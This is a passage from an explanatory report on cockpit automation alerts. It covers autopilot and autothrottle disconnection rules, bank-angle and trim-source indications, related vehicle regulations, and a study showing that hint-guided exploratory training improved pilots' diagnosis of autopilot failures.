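The thresholds also involve a compromise. Suppose an autopilot passes 75 per cent of its authority harmlessly on one flight in 1,000, and because of a dangerous masked fault on one in 100,000. About 99 of every 100 alerts would then be harmless, and pilots would soon learn to expect false alarms. This is a reason to keep the first alert silent, but pilots then have to look at the display to notice it. Boeing shows the alert in place of the autopilot's status label, close to the mode annunciator, which pilots often miss. The alert stays on until the autopilot needs less than half its authority, so it doesn't flicker as the wheel moves back and forth around the threshold.

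### Which way to roll

The "bank angle" alarm on flight 182 gave no direction, and the captain's first input was the wrong way. SKYbrary's *SE201* (2022) describes how the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of US government and industry, studied 18 loss-of-control events. Excessive bank played a role in six. The team asked manufacturers to include bank alerts and recovery guidance in airliner programmes launched after 1 January 2015.

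SKYbrary (2018) gives an example of what the team wanted. If an aircraft banks too far right, an alert sounds and an amber cue appears on the attitude display. If the bank keeps increasing, the words change to "bank angle, roll left" and a red arrow shows the way back to level. The 45-degree warning on Boeing's system works similarly.

A spoken direction such as "roll right" should help with the error in the roll-reversal experiments, because the pilot doesn't have to interpret the moving horizon line. Those experiments show the need for a spoken direction, but they didn't test whether one helps.

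The "Roll right" alert might also have come a little late for flight 182. The bank passed 45 degrees only after the captain had begun turning the wheel left, so the alert would have interrupted his mistake rather than prevented it.

Arrows can also confuse pilots. The FAA's circular warns designers of head-up displays, which project flight data in front of the windscreen, that a pilot could mistake a cue to move the stick left for a pointer to the nearest horizon, or the reverse, so the two have to look clearly different.

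A more general remedy would compare what the autopilot has been told to do with what the aircraft is doing. SKYbrary's *SE032* calls for designs that alert the crew when the two differ significantly. On flight 182, the aircraft turned back well short of its selected heading. An alert based on that reversal would have shown that the aircraft was not turning as commanded, without anyone having to interpret the wheel, whose position did not confirm the turn.

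### Which system is moving the control

The Lion Air captain thought the speed trim system was turning his trim wheels. He needed to know which system was commanding the motor, so a roll or bank alert would not have helped him.

The mode annunciator doesn't fill this gap, because it doesn't show the source of a movement. The FAA's circular comes closer, with a note on systems that put an aircraft out of trim on purpose, such as speed trim. Under the note, such a system doesn't need an alert, but "where appropriate" the crew should have some other indication that it is operating.

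A small label reading "speed trim" or "MCAS" whenever either system ran the motor would be an indication of this kind. It would have given the Denpasar captain the name of the system, and it could have shown the engineers in Jakarta that speed trim wasn't the cause. On the next flight, the crew would have had to read it while the stick shaker was going and several other alerts were showing.

SKYbrary's *NTSB Safety Recommendations Report Arising from the Boeing 737 MAX-8 Fatal Accidents* explains that US rules address this problem by requiring alerts to be easy to detect and understand even when several come at once. The FAA had exempted the MAX from its crew-alerting standard. AviationPros' *As Boeing Pushes for Exemption for MAX 10, Report to FAA Critiques* reports that MITRE, a federally funded research organisation, concluded that the exemption contributed to both MAX crashes.

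Another approach is to prevent the false data that sets off the alerts. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes a new angle-of-attack system for the 737-10 that should make false air data less likely and that shortens the checklist for a failure. Fewer false alerts leave the pilot more attention for the trim wheel. Unlike adding a label, this approach answers the objection that every new alert competes with the others.

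### What the US rule requires

The US rule, which the FAA's circular reprints, requires a display of the current mode, including armed modes and automatic changes. The position of a selector switch doesn't count as an indication, because it shows only what a pilot asked for. None of the rule's 14 paragraphs requires a control to move when the automation acts, so a manufacturer can comply with moving or still thrust levers, and with a column or a passive sidestick.

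The requirements for disconnection are stricter for the autopilot than for the autothrottle.

| | Autopilot | Autothrottle |
|---|---|---|
| When it disconnects | A warning that each pilot can see and hear | A caution to each pilot, with sound optional |
| Quick-disconnect control | On both control wheels or their equivalent | On the thrust levers |
| When a pilot pushes against it | It may not create a hazard | It may not create a hazard, and the levers must move without excessive force |

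The circular treats the autopilot differently because a pilot has to take over at once when it disconnects. The sound should continue until someone silences it. If an autopilot can work in pitch and roll separately, each axis needs its own indication. On the Aeroflot A310, the only indication that the autopilot had released the ailerons was a light.

The circular also suggests that the autopilot should disengage when a pilot applies significant force against it, and gives 25 pounds as a suitable figure for some aircraft outside the approach. If the pilot applies less force than that for a long time, the automatic trim shouldn't move in the opposite direction and create a hazard, as it did at Nagoya.

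The crew must have a positive indication that the autothrottle is engaged. The Gulfstream at Teterboro displayed such a message, but its crew didn't realise the autothrottle was on. The circular also calls for designs that prevent accidental engagement, for example with separate actions to arm and engage the system, which would address this mistake earlier.

A disconnection alert wouldn't have helped the crews of Turkish Airlines 1951 or Asiana 214, because their autothrottles were still engaged when the levers stayed at idle. Another paragraph of the rule covers this case by requiring a means of keeping the aircraft within an acceptable speed range while the automation is in use. The circular's reason is that relying on crews to notice the airspeed isn't adequate. But it accepts a design that only sounds a low-speed alert and leaves the automation in the same mode, if the alert comes early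 enough. For an aircraft set up to land, it suggests an alert at about 1.13 times the reference stall speed.

The US Department of Transportation describes the rule as covering new designs and significant changes to existing ones, so an older aircraft can keep flying for decades without these alerts. The FAA still lists the circular as active, now under the title *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2*.

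### Rules for cars

International vehicle regulations also rely on signals and driver checks rather than on the wheel's movement. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 and amended since, covers automated lane keeping that the driver can stop supervising. The car must display a symbol and a signal noticeable in peripheral vision to show that the system is active. The signal can be, for example, a lit section of the steering wheel's rim, which would work equally well if the wheel stayed still.

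When the system needs the driver to take over, it must normally wait at least ten seconds before it starts bringing the car to a stop. When the driver takes hold of the wheel in response, the system may hand over control only if it also confirms that the driver is attentive. This avoids the weakness of checks that measure only torque.

UN Regulation No. 171, which took effect in 2024, covers assistance that the driver must supervise. It requires systems to monitor where the driver is looking as well as the driver's hands, and to give increasingly insistent warnings.

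### Hands on the controls, eyes on the display

Some airlines tell pilots to keep their hands on or near the controls at low altitude. The Delft icing flights support this, since nearly all the pilots who felt the column drift were holding it. But a low-altitude policy would cover only some of the accidents. Flight 182 was above 10,000 feet when its autopilot ran out of authority, and the China Airlines 747 was at 41,000. Pilots can't usefully hold a column for a whole ocean crossing. An alert when the autopilot reaches 75 per cent of its authority would let them keep their hands free until they need to be on the controls, which is what the FAA's circular intends.

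A pilot who hears a bank alarm should look at the attitude display before turning the wheel. In the four seconds before the alarm on flight 182, the bank was growing at about 3 degrees per second, so a one-second look would have added only about 3 degrees. During the captain's left input, the bank reached about 49 degrees. But startled pilots tend to act first, and some pilots in the experiments looked at the display and misread it. Simulator practice with unexpected banks in both directions seems more promising than a written reminder.

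Sriwijaya's manual already called for upset recovery training every two years, according to *B735, en-route, north northwest of Jakarta Indonesia, 2021*. The investigators thought the lack of a national standard may have kept the airline from carrying out the training adequately. The Indonesian authorities then began writing a requirement and guidance. A training requirement in a manual is weak evidence that pilots can perform a recovery, and flight hours didn't protect the pilots in the roll-reversal experiment from errors either.

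A 2026 draft of the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* for the 737 calls for initial and recurrent training in which pilots practise deciding which alert to deal with first when a single malfunction sets off several. The Lion Air crews faced this problem without this training.

General advice to monitor more closely has much less support. Dekker objected that it leaves the faulty design in place, and the FAA required speed protection for essentially the same reason. Training is more likely to help if it gives pilots something specific to look for and practice in working out what has failed.

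### Learning to diagnose an autopilot

van Leeuwen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Using problem-based exploratory training to improve pilot understanding of autopilot functions*, tested training of this kind on 45 Dutch general aviation pilots. All of them could fly on instruments, but none had qualified on a type of airliner. They flew a simulated Piper Seneca with a three-axis autopilot in Delft's moving simulator.

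The pilots had two hours of training, in three groups of 15. They first learned an autopilot function in a routine flight, then met a failure that affected it. One group had to work out the failure alone. A second group did so with two hints, including a question about whether they could find out their current heading. The control group learned about the failure and the correct response before the flight. All three groups then heard the answer and practised it by flying the failure again.

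After a break, the pilots flew six test flights, four with new failures and two with failures from the training. They had to say what had failed and select the most capable autopilot modes that still worked.

| Training | Failures correctly diagnosed | Median score on written test |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration with hints | 74.3% | 7 out of 10 |
| Exploration alone | 51.4% | 6 out of 10 |
| Answer given first | 48.6% | 7 out of 10 |

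The group with hints did significantly better than each of the other two (*p* = 0.004 and *p* = 0.001), which didn't differ significantly from each other. (The percentages give whole numbers of answers only if each pilot was scored on seven failures, but the paper describes six test flights.) The written scores didn't differ significantly, so the hints seem to have improved the pilots' reasoning about failures without adding to the facts they knew.

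Both exploring groups took about two minutes on average to find the right modes, compared with about two and a half for the control group. Only the exploring group without hints was significantly faster than the control group after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

Two of the test failures resembled the problem of a misleading control. In one, the roll servo failed just after takeoff, and the autopilot couldn't make the turn that the flight director kept commanding. In the other, the elevator servo jammed in a climb. A pilot had to notice that the command and the response no longer matched, then fly by hand while following the flight director's guidance.

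van Leeuwen and colleagues didn't measure whether the pilots used the movement of the column to reach a diagnosis. The pilots also knew that the researchers were testing them, and they took the test on the same day as the training. An airline pilot might not meet a failure like these until years after the course.
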